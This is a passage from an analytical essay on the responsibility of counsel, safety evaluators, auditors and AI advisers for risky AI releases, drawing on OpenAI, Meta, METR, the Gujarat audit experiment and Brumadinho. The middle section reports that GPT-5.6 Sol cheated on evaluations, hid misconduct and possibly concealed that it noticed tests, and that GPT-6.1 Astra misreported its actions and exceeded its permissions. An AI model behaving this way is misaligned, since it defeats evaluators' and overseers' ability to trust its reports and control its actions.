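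Counsel also has to correct people who exaggerate her caution. If a worried engineer tells his team that legal has banned a release when she only raised a doubt about it, she should say so, even if she is pleased with the result.

People who hear about a clearance secondhand should check it with its author. Murati did, but Sutskever admitted that he hadn't, and told the lawyers that secondhand knowledge is "an invitation for further investigation". If each person who passes on a legal opinion reports it accurately nine times out of ten, the chance that it is still accurate after three retellings is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 73 percent. The executive can avoid most of that loss by asking counsel what she wrote.

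Reviewing a model that is probably harmless can still set a precedent for more powerful ones. Microsoft deployed a version of GPT-4 in India through Bing before the Deployment Safety Board had evaluated it. Rosie Campbell, a former OpenAI employee, testified that the model wasn't a huge risk but that the company needed to set strong precedents as the technology became more powerful, according to TechCrunch's *Elon Musk's lawsuit is putting OpenAI's safety record under the microscope*.

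Campbell seems to be right, because a company that reviews only the models it already considers dangerous will miss the ones it wrongly considers safe. If reviewing every small update takes too much time, the company can write an exemption and let the safety board decide when it applies. It shouldn't rely on the person who wants to skip the review to report that the lawyers have waived it.

### Meta's content standards

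OpenAI's lawyers apparently never gave the clearance that Altman is said to have reported, but Meta's lawyers and policy staff do seem to have approved its chatbot standards. In August 2025, Reuters reported on an internal Meta document of more than 200 pages that told staff and contractors what behaviour to accept from the company's chatbots. The standards allowed a chatbot to have "romantic or sensual" conversations with a child. Reuters said that Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff had approved the standards, as had its chief ethicist.

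Meta confirmed that the document was genuine but said the passages were errors and inconsistent with its policies. It removed them after Reuters asked about them.

This reply defends Meta's policies but makes the people who approved the document look worse. If the passages were errors, several departments approved a rule that most parents would have objected to immediately. If the approvers noticed the passages and accepted them, it is hard to see why Meta calls them errors. Perhaps somebody added the passages later, or each department read only the pages that concerned it. The public doesn't know who read what, so it can't fairly blame any particular person, but it can fairly ask each approver what they read.

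The document also contained a caveat that the standards didn't necessarily describe "ideal or even preferable" behaviour. This is the familiar defence that an adviser allowed something without recommending it, but it is weaker when the adviser's opinion helps to train a chatbot. If contractors judge a chatbot's answers against a list of acceptable behaviour, they will pass those the list permits, and the chatbot will probably learn to give more of them.

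The approvers are responsible for different things. The lawyers are responsible for whether the standards were legal and, if they checked only that, for making that clear. A lawyer who saw the passage about children and asked only whether a statute prohibited it can't claim that her role prevented her from speaking up, since the profession's rules let her raise moral objections.

If Meta is right that the passages contradicted its own policies, the policy staff are in a worse position, because it is hard to think of a mistake they were better placed to catch. The engineers knew more than the others about how the chatbots would behave under such rules and how reliably the software could tell that a user was a child, so they answer for whether they shared that knowledge.

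The chief ethicist has the fewest excuses. A lawyer or engineer can say, with some justification, that someone else had the job of deciding whether the standards were morally acceptable, but an ethicist can hardly say that. If the ethicist approved the document without reading the passages about children, the approval may also have misled other departments into thinking the moral question was settled.

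### Confidential reasoning

Meta's standards became public because Reuters obtained them, and the GPT-4 Turbo dispute became public through a lawsuit. Most releases involve neither a leak nor a lawsuit, so outsiders rarely learn what the advisers wrote.

Companies have decent reasons for this. A detailed account of how a model breaks into computers could help criminals, and Watzel's worry about candour applies to company lawyers too. But American courts generally protect confidential legal advice and not business advice. A lawyer who writes that a release is lawful can expect her memo to stay secret, but if she adds that the release is reckless, a court may order the company to hand over that part. Rules that help lawyers be candid about the law can therefore discourage them from putting the danger in writing. Lawyers can partly avoid this problem by raising the danger with the safety body,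 whose job is to consider it.

A developer's framework is a public promise, and outsiders can't judge whether the developer has kept it without knowing how the developer interprets it. OpenAI, for example, publishes its framework and evaluations of its models, according to TechCrunch. A developer that publishes this much could also publish a page explaining how it interpreted any disputed clause. That interpretation is different from legal advice about whether someone might sue, which the developer could keep private.

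Secrecy also makes outsiders depend on employees to object. In October 2026, OpenAI defended firing safety researchers over an alleged breach of trust, according to CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"*. The researchers said their dismissal would make safety workers afraid to raise concerns. Companies need to be able to dismiss people who betray real secrets. But if employees can't read counsel's reasoning and fear losing their jobs for asking about it, counsel's mistakes are likely to go uncorrected before the release.

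### Who designed the procedure?

Thompson's proposal to hold named people responsible for an organisation's structure helps with the hospital case. Somebody at the company decided that a legal memo and a risk report had to be on file but didn't have to be favourable. Somebody also decided to ask counsel about only one clause. Those decisions affected every model the company released, while counsel's memo affected only one. But the people who made them may have left years before the attack, and an investigator who looks only at the release will miss them.

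The same signatures can reflect very different levels of review. Suppose four departments approve a long document containing one terrible passage, and a careful reader has an even chance of noticing it. If all four read the whole document independently, the chance that everyone misses the passage is 0.5⁴, or about 6 percent. If each department reads only its own quarter, the chance is 50 percent. An executive sees four signatures in both cases and can't tell which procedure the departments followed. Whoever designed the sign-off could have required each department to record what it read.

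OpenAI's management did not always tell the board about releases. Shivon Zilis, a former board member, testified that the board had "voiced extreme concern" about ChatGPT being released without any communication with them, according to Khaleej Times. Another director, Tasha McCauley, learned about the India release only when an employee told her as she was leaving a meeting, according to the New Yorker investigation. Altman had briefed the board for many hours without mentioning it.

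If this is accurate, Altman is to blame for the omission. But directors who rely on the chief executive to report every exception will hear only about those he chooses to report. After the first unpleasant surprise, the board could have told the safety committee to report to it directly.

A good procedure must also protect the record of who objected. The New Yorker investigation describes an earlier board vote on OpenAI's unusual corporate structure, in which Holden Karnofsky, then a director, reportedly voted no. A lawyer for the board said that his dissent might be "a flag to investigate further", and the minutes then recorded an abstention, apparently without his consent. OpenAI disputes this, saying that several employees remember him abstaining, and it provided the minutes. Requiring directors who vote no to write and sign their own entry in the minutes would have prevented this dispute.

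Blaming the designers can let everyone else excuse themselves by saying that the process failed. Thompson's idea doesn't support this excuse, because counsel still answers for what she wrote even if the procedure made her mistake easier. Critics can also be unfair to designers, since any procedure looks foolish after the one disaster it didn't prevent. It is more reasonable to ask what a designer did once she knew about a gap. Lawyers often help write these procedures. If counsel drafted the rule that requires a written answer about the law but not about the danger, she can't complain that nobody asked her about hospitals.

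## What do safety evaluators and auditors answer for when they call a risk acceptable?

In the hospital case, the risk analyst reported that the remaining risk was acceptable. He can't say he only read the rules, because he was assessing the danger itself. Many developers also ask a third-party evaluator, an outside body that tests a model and reports on its risks, to look for the same dangers.

Safety evaluators and auditors make three claims that sound alike. "We found no dangerous capability" describes the test results. "The risk is below 1 percent" is an estimate that has to cover everything the tests left out. "Release is acceptable" is a judgement about what to do, so it also depends on how much good the model would do and how bad the harm would be. An evaluator can be right about the test results and still be wrong about the risk and the release decision.

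### How much evidence is enough?

In 1953 the philosopher Richard Rudner argued that scientists make a value judgement whenever they accept a hypothesis. Evidence never makes a hypothesis certain, so scientists have to decide when the evidence is strong enough, and Rudner thought this depends on how serious a mistake would be. We want much better evidence that a drug contains no lethal ingredient than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. Philosophers call the chance of making such a mistake inductive risk.

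The same idea gives a rule for releasing a model. Let B be the benefit people lose if the company withholds a model that would have been harmless, L the loss if it releases one that causes serious harm, and p the probability of that harm. Releasing the model has an expected cost of p × L, and withholding it has an expected cost of (1 − p) × B. Release is justified only if the first number is smaller, which means that

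p < B / (B + L)

If B is 10 and L is 990, the threshold is 10/1,000, or 1 percent. At a 2 percent risk, the expected loss is 19.8 from releasing the model and 9.8 from withholding it. If the harm were much milder, with an L of 90, the company could accept a risk of up to 10 percent.

The company may also have a third option of testing for another month. If that would reliably reveal the danger and the delay would cost only 1, releasing the model immediately is justified only if the probability of danger is below 1/991, or about 0.1 percent.

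Suppose that one in ten models of this kind has a dangerous capability, and that releasing such a model leads to the harm. An evaluator's tests detect the capability 80 percent of the time and never raise a false alarm. Out of 1,000 models, 100 are dangerous and the tests catch 80 of them. The other 920 pass, including 20 dangerous ones, so a model that passes still has a 2.2 percent chance of being dangerous. The evaluator can truthfully say she found nothing, but the risk is more than twice the 1 percent threshold.

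If her tests caught 95 percent of dangerous models, only 5 of the 905 that passed would be dangerous, about 0.6 percent, and release would be justified. She would say "we found no dangerous capability" in both cases. An evaluator who doesn't report how likely her tests were to find the danger leaves out what the executive most needs to know.

### Who should set the threshold?

Another philosopher, Richard Jeffrey, replied to Rudner in 1956 that scientists don't need to accept or reject hypotheses. They can report a probability and let other people decide what to do with it. One finding can matter to many decisions, and the scientist may not know who will use it. Being wrong about whether a polio vaccine contains live virus is much worse if doctors will give it to children than if vets will give it to animals.

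On Jeffrey's view, an evaluator should report p and leave B and L to someone else. This is attractive because nobody elected the evaluator to decide how much risk the public should bear. It also discourages her from exaggerating a danger to make sure the company takes it seriously.

Rudner had anticipated this reply. He thought a scientist who reports a probability of 2 percent has accepted the hypothesis that the probability is 2 percent, and has to decide whether the evidence for it is good enough. Jeffrey can answer that being fairly confident of something is different from accepting a further claim about one's confidence.

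Heather Douglas made a more practical objection in 2000. She examined studies of rats exposed to dioxin, a toxic chemical, in which pathologists had to decide whether growths on the rats' liver slides were cancerous. Experts disagreed about some of the slides. Counting the borderline growths as cancer raises more false alarms, while not counting them misses more real dangers. Pathologists have to make this choice before they have any probability to report, and an official who receives only the final number can't undo it. Douglas concludes that scientists, like everyone else, have to consider the foreseeable consequences of being wrong. But she doesn't let them treat their values as evidence, so hoping that a chemical is safe is no reason to believe it is.

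Jeffrey seems to be right about the final threshold and Douglas about the work that comes before it. A legislature, or at least a safety framework written before the tests, should set how much risk is acceptable. The company is a poor choice to set this limit because strangers bear most of the loss. If lawsuits and bad publicity would cost it only 40 of the 990 in losses, its own threshold is 10/50, or 20 percent, and it may sincerely consider a 5 percent risk low. The evaluator should record her borderline decisions and show how the result would change if they had gone the other way. If she calls a release "acceptable" when nobody has given her a threshold, she has chosen one herself and has to defend it.

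### GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6.1 Astra

METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, had to make many borderline decisions when it evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026. METR (2026) tried to measure the model's time horizon, roughly the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that it can complete half the time. The model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same setup. In one task, for example, it extracted hidden source code that gave away the expected answer. The estimate depended heavily on how METR counted the cheating:

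| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | none given |

METR published all three estimates and said that none was robust. It still concluded that the model wouldn't enable fully automated AI research and didn't reach the "Critical" threshold for self-improvement in OpenAI's safety framework. It based this judgement on other test scores, which OpenAI had supplied, and on the long-term trend in AI. These suggested that the model was not significantly beyond the best existing ones.

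The judgement may well be right, but someone who read only the conclusion would probably assume that METR's own measurements supported it. Comparing a new model with existing ones can also miss gradual growth in capability. If each of ten models is 10 percent more capable than the one before, none is a dramatic advance, but the last is about 2.6 times as capable as the model that preceded all ten.

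OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve METR's report. METR says it understood that they would check only for confidential information, and that it didn't change its conclusions. But OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusion about risk that relied on non-public information, and METR warned readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight. Two weeks later, OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) stated that the model didn't reach the lower "High" threshold for self-improvement. METR's conclusion concerned only the "Critical" threshold, so it gives limited support to OpenAI's stronger claim.

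METR was also partly reassured that OpenAI had caught Sol cheating and hiding its misconduct, because OpenAI would then probably notice something worse. METR added that it might worry more if future models misbehaved less visibly, because they might have learned to avoid detection. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* reports that Apollo Research, another evaluator, found that Sol said far less often than its predecessor that it knew it was being tested. This may complicate METR's reasoning, since Sol may notice tests less often, or it may notice them and not say so.

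METR deserves credit for these caveats, and it would be unfair to blame METR if OpenAI or a journalist left them out. But like a lawyer, METR should correct anyone it sees citing its report as proof of safety.

In September 2026 OpenAI's own tests of a later model, GPT-6.1 Astra, went badly. Ray (2026) reports in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* that the company had planned to release it in October but confirmed on 28 September that it would not. In the tests, the model sometimes misreported what it had done and tended to go beyond the tasks it had permission to do, according to Rai (2026) in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*. The Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns* reports that it did worse than its predecessor in two safety evaluations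 but doesn't identify them.

Evaluators can show that a model is unsafe more easily than they can show it is safe. If a model exceeds its permissions in a test, that proves it can do so, whereas METR had to rule out abilities that its tests couldn't measure well. The decision also suggests that a developer's own testers can sometimes stop a launch, although OpenAI was under unusual scrutiny after its models broke into another company's systems that summer.

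Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that safety always involves "a trade-off" and that the model "didn't quite meet the bar". Somebody at OpenAI must therefore have decided how much bad behaviour the model's benefits could justify. Outsiders still can't tell how strict that standard was, or whether a slightly better model would have passed.

### Who pays the auditor?

The best evidence on how auditors behave when they depend on their clients comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996, many of the state's most polluting plants have had to submit a yearly environmental audit, and each plant hired and paid its own auditor. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year experiment with 473 plants, conducted with the state regulator.

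About half the plants kept the usual system. For the rest, the researchers assigned auditors at random and paid them a flat fee from a central pool. Engineers then made unannounced visits to repeat a fifth of the measurements. The fee was 45,000 rupees in the first year. The other plants reported paying about 24,000 on average, which was less than a proper audit usually cost. In the second year, the more accurate auditors also earned more.

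Under the usual system, auditors falsely reported about 29 percent of readings as within the legal limit. For one air pollutant, they reported that only 7 percent of plants exceeded the limit, but repeat measurements showed that 59 percent did. Nearly three quarters of the auditors' readings for that pollutant were just below the limit.

The new system reduced false reports of compliance by about 80 percent, to roughly 5 percent of readings. Auditors who worked under both systems reported higher pollution under the new one, so the improvement didn't come only from hiring more honest people. The plants, especially the dirtiest ones, also reduced their pollution.

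Under the old system, an auditor could not audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and the regulator could ban auditors who filed false reports. These safeguards evidently weren't enough while the plants chose and paid the auditors. But Duflo and colleagues introduced several changes together, so they can't say how much each one helped. They think the changes reinforced one another, since repeat measurements do less good if a lenient auditor can still expect plants to rehire her.

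The experiment matters for AI because it shows that the same auditor can be more truthful when the client can't replace her. METR says in *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* that it accepts no payment for its risk assessments, although developers give it access to their models and free use of them. But Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) point out in *Frontier AI Auditing* that evaluators need good relations with developers to get access to future models, so they may feel pressure to soften their findings. Access can therefore influence findings much as a fee would. A regulator could reduce this pressure by choosing the evaluator and requiring the developer to give her access.

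Other parts of the experiment would be harder to copy. Pollution has agreed units and a legal limit, and a second team can measure the same chimney ten days later. A second team evaluating GPT-5.6 Sol might disagree with METR about how to count cheating. Random assignment also requires plenty of qualified auditors. The experiment had 42 working audit firms in its first year, while Brundage and colleagues estimate that specialised organisations employ only a few hundred people full time to evaluate the safety of advanced AI. Gujarat's regulator could also cut off a plant's electricity, so an honest report had consequences.

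Many auditors in Gujarat also seem to have invented their readings, but nothing suggests that METR or Apollo does this. AI evaluators are probably more like the accountants in Moore's experiment, who sincerely favoured an imaginary client. Having a second team repeat the tests can expose invented numbers, but is less likely to expose a sincere bias that both teams share.

Brundage and colleagues mention several alternatives, including payment by insurers or from a fund run by a regulator. They don't recommend any yet because there is so little evidence. That is reasonable, but developers and regulators could get some evidence by randomly assigning evaluators to a few models.

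### The dam at Brumadinho

On 25 January 2019, a mining-waste dam owned by the mining company Vale collapsed near Brumadinho, Brazil, killing 270 people, or 272 counting two unborn children. Four months earlier, the Brazilian subsidiary of TÜV SÜD, a German certification company, had declared the dam stable. Último Segundo's *Justiça alemã decide se TÜV Süd responderá por tragédia em Brumadinho* (2026) explains that Vale needed such a declaration twice a year to keep the dam operating. The certifier was therefore much closer to an approver with a veto than to an adviser Vale could ignore.

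The certificate relied on a safety factor of 1.09, according to Folhapress' *Ação civil na Alemanha contra empresa ligada a Brumadinho tem novas audiências* (2026). A safety factor is a structure's strength divided by the load it has to bear, so a dam at 1 is about to fail and a dam at 1.09 has 9 percent to spare. Engineers commonly handle inductive risk by agreeing on a minimum margin in advance and requiring a larger one where a failure would be worse. An expert appointed by a Munich court will assess whether 1.09 was enough.

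Brazilian prosecutors say the certificate was false, and that internal emails from May 2018 suggest TÜV SÜD's staff knew the dam was unstable but gave in to pressure from Vale. The victims' families allege that staff had warned of losing contracts with Vale if they refused to certify the dam, according to TNOnline's *Tribunal de Munique realiza audiências em processo contra TÜV SÜD*. The company denies responsibility. It says the dam was stable when its subsidiary issued the declarations, that the subsidiary followed Brazilian law and technical standards, and that an official inspection in November 2018 found no safety problems. The German parent also says it had no part in issuing the declarations.

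TÜV SÜD also argues that nobody has conclusively shown a causal link between its certification and the collapse. This may be true, since a certificate doesn't physically weaken a dam. But the families argue that if the company had refused to certify the dam, there would have been evacuations, limits on operations and warnings to the public. If they are right, the certificate contributed to the deaths even if it didn't cause the collapse. An AI evaluator could similarly say that she didn't make the model dangerous, but her report may be the reason people were exposed to it.

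Families, survivors and two local governments are seeking more than €600 million from TÜV SÜD in a Munich civil court, which will apply Brazilian law. On 2 December 2026 the court began hearing three of the company's engineers, and Último Segundo expects a decision in 2027.

The criminal cases are less certain. In May, Folhapress reported that German prosecutors still hadn't charged a TÜV SÜD manager seven years after receiving a complaint about him, and that the ten-year time limit could run out. The prosecutors blamed the complexity of the case and the difficulty of getting and translating Brazilian documents. *Brumadinho* (Costa, 2026) reports that in June one of Brazil's highest courts was considering requests that could invalidate the Brazilian criminal case, which includes charges of intentional homicide. Nearly eight years after the collapse, the families still don't know whether the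 certifier owes them anything.

### What the new rules ask of auditors

In July 2026 Illinois became the first American state to require outside audits of AI developers, according to DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026). The law, SB 315, requires developers with annual revenue above $500 million to hire an independent auditor every year. In the version the state senate passed (Illinois General Assembly, *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*), the audits start in 2028. The auditor and the developer may not have a financial interest in each other, and the fee can't depend on the result. The lead auditor must sign the report, which describes the auditor's methods and any conflicts of interest, and the developer must publish a redacted copy.

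These rules are useful, but the developer still chooses and pays the auditor, as the plants in Gujarat did. An auditor who hopes to be rehired next year has a reason to be lenient even if this year's fee is fixed.

The auditor also has a narrower job than the public may expect. She reports whether the developer substantially complied with the law, including the requirement to follow its own safety framework. She doesn't say that releasing a model is acceptable, although a company that passes will be tempted to suggest that she did.

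Even this narrower job involves difficult interpretation. Under the Illinois General Assembly text, a cyberattack risk is catastrophic only if the model acts with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision" and the attack could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. An auditor in the hospital case would have to decide whether pressing a confirmation button is meaningful oversight, which is nearly the same question that counsel got wrong.

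The penalties apply to developers. Only the state's attorney general can enforce the law, and fines can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). The senate's text forbids developers to make materially false statements about catastrophic risk, with an exception for reasonable statements made in good faith. A developer could cite a favourable audit as evidence that its statement was reasonable, so a careless auditor might protect the developer without facing a fine herself. People can at least see from her signature whom to question. Victims seeking damages from her would probably have to sue for negligence, which rarely helps people who had no dealings with the auditor.

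An early version of California's SB 813 would have let state-approved private bodies certify AI models, and given developers of certified models a defence in some injury lawsuits. This would have encouraged companies to seek certification, but certifiers might have competed for business by being lenient, and victims could have lost a claim against the developer without gaining one against the certifier. An early version of another California bill, AB 1405, would have required AI auditors to register with the state and let the public report their misconduct. This would have put more direct pressure on auditors, though registration doesn't show whether a particular audit was good.

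President Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed a White House accord on 29 September 2026 that also calls for external auditors, the Associated Press reported. But the accord is voluntary, so it creates no new legal penalty for auditors who do poor work or for the companies that hire them. The FRONTIER Act, a bill introduced in Congress in July, would require independent audits and set a single national standard, according to Shumaker's *Illinois Raises the Bar for Frontier AI Governance*. It could therefore replace some of the state rules.

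Making auditors pay for every harmful release they cleared would have the same drawback as punishing lawyers for honest mistakes. An auditor would bear the loss from a wrong approval but gain nothing from a right one. Her B, and therefore her threshold, would be close to zero, so she would refuse to clear anything. An auditor who can't be sued and fears losing the client has the opposite incentive. Her L is close to zero, so almost any risk looks acceptable to her. In the second year in Gujarat, auditors earned more for reporting accurately, whether the news was good or bad. Liability for AI auditors could likewise depend on whether they honestly reported their tests, doubts and conflicts of interest.

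## Who is responsible when the adviser is an AI system?

Pay and penalties can make a human auditor more careful because she has money and a reputation to lose. An AI system can now write much the same report, but it owns nothing and no court can fine it. If the report is wrong and people die, everyone involved may be tempted to blame the AI system.

The chance of catching an AI system's mistakes depends on how its advice is used. The executive in the hospital case might ask a chatbot whether the clause about human direction covers her model and act on the answer, with no professional to catch its mistakes. Counsel might have an AI system draft her memo and then sign it herself. She can catch mistakes in the draft, provided she reads it. Or the company might let an AI system run the hacking tests and report whether the new model is safe to release. Someone may sign that report too, but perhaps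 nobody at the company could have checked it.

### Can the system itself be to blame?

On Blomberg's account, people are responsible for what they do if they act freely, understand the moral significance of the act, are capable of feelings such as guilt, and have motives of their own. AI advisers meet some of these conditions better than they meet others.

AI advisers have a kind of control, because they can respond to reasons. If an executive points out a sentence that a chatbot overlooked, it will often change its answer. But it may also change its answer if she merely sounds annoyed. A lawyer who gives in to an annoyed client could have held firm, and it is unclear whether a chatbot could have done so in any sense that would justify blaming it.

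A chatbot can also write a decent paragraph on why it is wrong to shut down a hospital. This is weak evidence that it understands, because its developer trained it on a vast amount of human writing about right and wrong, and it might produce the paragraph whether or not it understood. The evidence would be stronger if the system raised the danger to hospitals without being asked about them, which counsel did not do.

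Moral feeling is harder to establish. Chatbots apologise readily, but nobody knows whether any of them feels anything, and many philosophers doubt it. There would be little point in blaming a system that can't feel guilt, because it couldn't take the blame to heart.

An AI adviser's motives may not be its own, because its developer adjusted it until it gave the answers the developer preferred. We blame adults for what they do even though their parents shaped their values when they were too young to argue back, but adults have had years to question those values, and their parents can't retrain them overnight.

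Current systems therefore don't clearly meet the conditions, and the doubts about feeling and motives are serious. Some scholars still want to hold AI systems responsible. *Human Perceptions on Moral Responsibility of AI* (Lima, Grgić-Hlača and Cha, 2021) traces the debate to an essay by Andreas Matthias, who argued that self-learning machines create a "responsibility gap". Nobody can fully control or foresee what such a machine will do, so it may be unfair to blame its makers or users. Some writers would fill the gap by treating the person and the machine as a joint agent and holding both responsible. Others point out that courts already hold corporations liable, although a corporation has no feelings. Opponents reply that holding a machine responsible is meaningless if it understands neither the consequences of its actions nor people's anger about them.

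The comparison with corporations works better for liability than for blame. A corporation has assets to pay victims with, and managers who dislike fines and can change what it does. Legislators could attach an insurance fund to an AI system, and the fund might then pay the families, but it would work just as well if the system were not to blame.

The dispute also matters less for the people involved than it seems, because blame isn't a fixed amount to be divided. The developer would be no less to blame if its chatbot were to blame too, and if the chatbot can't be blamed, nobody else has to take on the blame it would have deserved. If the developer, counsel and the executive were all careful, perhaps nobody is to blame for the deaths, as in the case of the careful counsel who was wrong anyway. That would be terrible for the families, but it wouldn't justify blaming someone who doesn't deserve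 it.

### Whom people blame in experiments

Many people are more willing than philosophers to blame a machine. *Does AI and Human Advice Mitigate Punishment for Selfish Behavior?* (Leib, Köbis and Soraperra, 2025) tested this with real money. Sixty people chose whether to keep 100 points or keep 60 and give 40 to a charity. Some had first read advice for or against the selfish option, written by either a person or GPT-4. Then 633 Americans evaluated the choices. They could spend up to 20 of their own points on punishment, and each point they spent took away three points from the person who had made the choice.

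The evaluators spent an average of 5.41 points to punish a selfish choice that followed no advice. They spent less if the person had received selfish advice, whether from a human (4.35 points) or an AI system (4.33 points). Selfish advice therefore partly excused people, and advice from an AI system excused them as much as advice from a human did. Leib and her colleagues had expected human advice to excuse them more.

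The evaluators also divided responsibility on a scale from 0 (all the decision-maker's) to 100 (all the adviser's). When people followed selfish advice, the average was 37.79 for human advisers and 35.74 for AI advisers. The gap is only two points, and the researchers call the result exploratory. The scale forced evaluators to use the pie model, because any responsibility they gave the adviser reduced the decision-maker's share.

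Carro and Lagnado (2026), in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, found a much larger gap. British and American participants read short stories in which someone loses money because an AI system or a person hacks into bank accounts. In some stories a human instructs an AI system, and in others the roles are swapped. The table shows how much participants blamed whoever gave the instruction, on a scale from 0 to 100.

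| Instruction | A human instructs an AI | An AI instructs a human |
|---|---|---|
| Make money by hacking bank accounts | 87 | 57 |
| Make money (the other party decides to hack) | 50 | 26 |

Participants blamed the AI system far less than the human for giving the same instruction. But swapping the roles also changed who received the instruction. When the AI system said "hack the bank", it was speaking to a human who could refuse, and participants may have excused the AI system because they thought the human's free choice mattered more. Leib and colleagues made a fairer comparison by keeping the decision-maker human and changing only the adviser, and they found a tiny gap between human and AI advisers. An instruction to commit a crime is also quite different from advice, and even more different from a permissive opinion.

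Two earlier studies had different results. In one, Lima and colleagues showed 200 people cases based on real defendants in Florida, in which a judge followed bail advice from a human or an AI program. Participants blamed both kinds of adviser about equally, but gave the human advisers more responsibility for doing and overseeing the task. They agreed most strongly that the adviser should justify the advice, and they wanted this almost as much from the program as from the human. In this report's terms, they wanted the program to be answerable even though they assigned it little blame.

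Starr, Malle and Williams (2021), in *I Need Your Advice... Human Perceptions of Robot Moral Advising Behaviors*, found that participants blamed a robot adviser more than a human one for the same advice. In the study's story, a repairman can divert a runaway train so that it kills one miner instead of four, and he asks an assistant what to do. When the assistant advised him not to divert it, participants gave a robot assistant a blame score of 5.3 out of 10 and a human assistant 3.4. When the assistant advised him to divert it, the scores were 4.2 and 3.3.

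However, the researchers excluded 38.9 percent of the people who read about the robot, because their written comments rejected a robot as a meaningful target of blame. If those people had all given the robot a zero, its average blame score for advising against the diversion would have been about 3.2 (5.3 × 0.61), slightly below the human's. The study therefore shows that people who are willing to blame robots blame them quite a lot, but it doesn't show that people in general blame robots more than humans.

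Another reason the studies disagree is that the advisers did different things. Advice to be selfish, an order to rob a bank and an opinion about a tragic dilemma are not equally bad, so people may have different reasons for blaming whoever gave them.

The evidence about how people judge themselves is weaker. *Following wrong suggestions* (Beretta, Zancanaro and Lepri, 2019) asked people to imagine buying a disappointing phone on the advice of a shop clerk or a computer. Those who had followed the computer felt less responsible for the choice (6.6 out of 10, compared with 8.4). But the researchers kept only 38 of their 85 participants, and the difference became statistically significant only when they asked a second time. If the difference is real, advisers and executives may feel more comfortable taking risks after asking a machine, even though observers don't excuse them any more for it.

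### Why these results don't settle who deserves blame

An experiment can show whom people blame but not whether they are right. Villagers once blamed bad harvests on women they called witches, and a survey would have found wide agreement. The form of the question also affects the answers. If researchers ask how much blame a robot deserves from 0 to 10, most people will choose a number out of politeness. Starr and colleagues also let participants explain their answers, and more than a third of those who read about the robot objected in their explanations.

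A further experiment by Carro and Lagnado illustrates how the blame people assign can differ from the blame deserved. It added the AI system's developer to the story. In one version, the developer's tests showed that the system could attack banks, and the developer released it anyway to beat competitors. In the other, the developer never ran the tests. Participants blamed the developer about equally in both, although ignoring a known danger usually seems worse than failing to look for it.

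Ordinary people's judgments still matter in practice, because jurors make them and companies can exploit them. Adding the developer to the story lowered participants' ratings of the human user but hardly affected their ratings of the AI system. A company might therefore hope to shift some of the blame onto its chatbot, but so far this seems a poor strategy, since participants also rated the developer as a major cause.

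### The people around the system

If an AI adviser can't answer for its advice, four groups might: its developers, those who deployed it to users, those who signed what it wrote, and those who acted on it.

The developer decides how to train the system and usually knows more than anyone else about how often it is wrong. The developer should be responsible for flaws that it knew about or could have found with reasonable tests, and for how it described the product. A company that advertises a chatbot's excellent legal reasoning cannot reasonably claim later that nobody should have relied on it.

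The deployer chooses where an AI system is used. A chatbot that is harmless when it recommends films may be dangerous on a hospital's website, and its developer may not know it is there.

A professional who signs an AI system's draft is as responsible for it as if she had written every word, because her name is the reason the executive trusts it. Courts already take this view of lawyers. Leib and colleagues cite fines of $1,000 to $15,000 for lawyers who relied on AI tools. Clients seem to take a similar view. *Asymmetric Trust Effects of Corrective AI in Expert Advisory Workflows* (Kim, Daneshi and colleagues, 2026) describes a study in which 157 people planned their courses with a human adviser, who in some versions had help from an AI assistant. People trusted the adviser less after a mistake, even though the final schedule was always correct. Seeing the AI assistant catch the mistake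 didn't make them trust the assistant more. The study measured trust in a low-stakes task, not blame, but it suggests that clients still judge the human adviser when an AI system helps.

AI drafting also gives a biased lawyer a new temptation to generate several drafts, sign the one she likes and discard the rest. Suppose the system reads the clause permissively one time in five. If she asks it five times and the drafts are independent, the chance of at least one permissive draft is 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67 percent. The executive will see a well-argued memo and won't know that as many as four other drafts went the other way. Doing this with human colleagues would be harder to hide, because five people would have to keep quiet about it.

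The automated safety report is the most difficult case. Suppose a company gives an employee ten minutes to approve 200 pages that an AI system has written about its new model. He signs because the launch is that afternoon. Madeleine Clare Elish, who studies automation, calls a person in his position a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the impact of a crash. He is partly to blame if he pretended to have checked the report, but whoever gave him ten minutes is probably more to blame. The report also needs checking because GPT-5.6 Sol cheated often in METR's tests, and a similar model might take shortcuts when it tests another model. If the AI evaluator is an earlier version of the model it is evaluating, the two may share blind spots.

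How responsible people are for acting on a chatbot's answer depends on what they could reasonably have known. An executive with a legal department has a poor excuse for asking a chatbot about a rule that protects strangers, while a tenant who can't afford a lawyer has a much better excuse for asking one about a letter from her landlord.

### Moffatt and Air Canada

A Canadian case shows how the law can deal with a chatbot's mistake without deciding anything about its mind. In November 2022 Jake Moffatt's grandmother died, and Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved passengers. The chatbot answered that customers could apply within 90 days of buying a ticket, even if they had already travelled. The answer linked to another page on the website, where the airline said it didn't accept applications after travel. Moffatt bought two tickets at full price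 and applied for the reduction, but the airline refused it.

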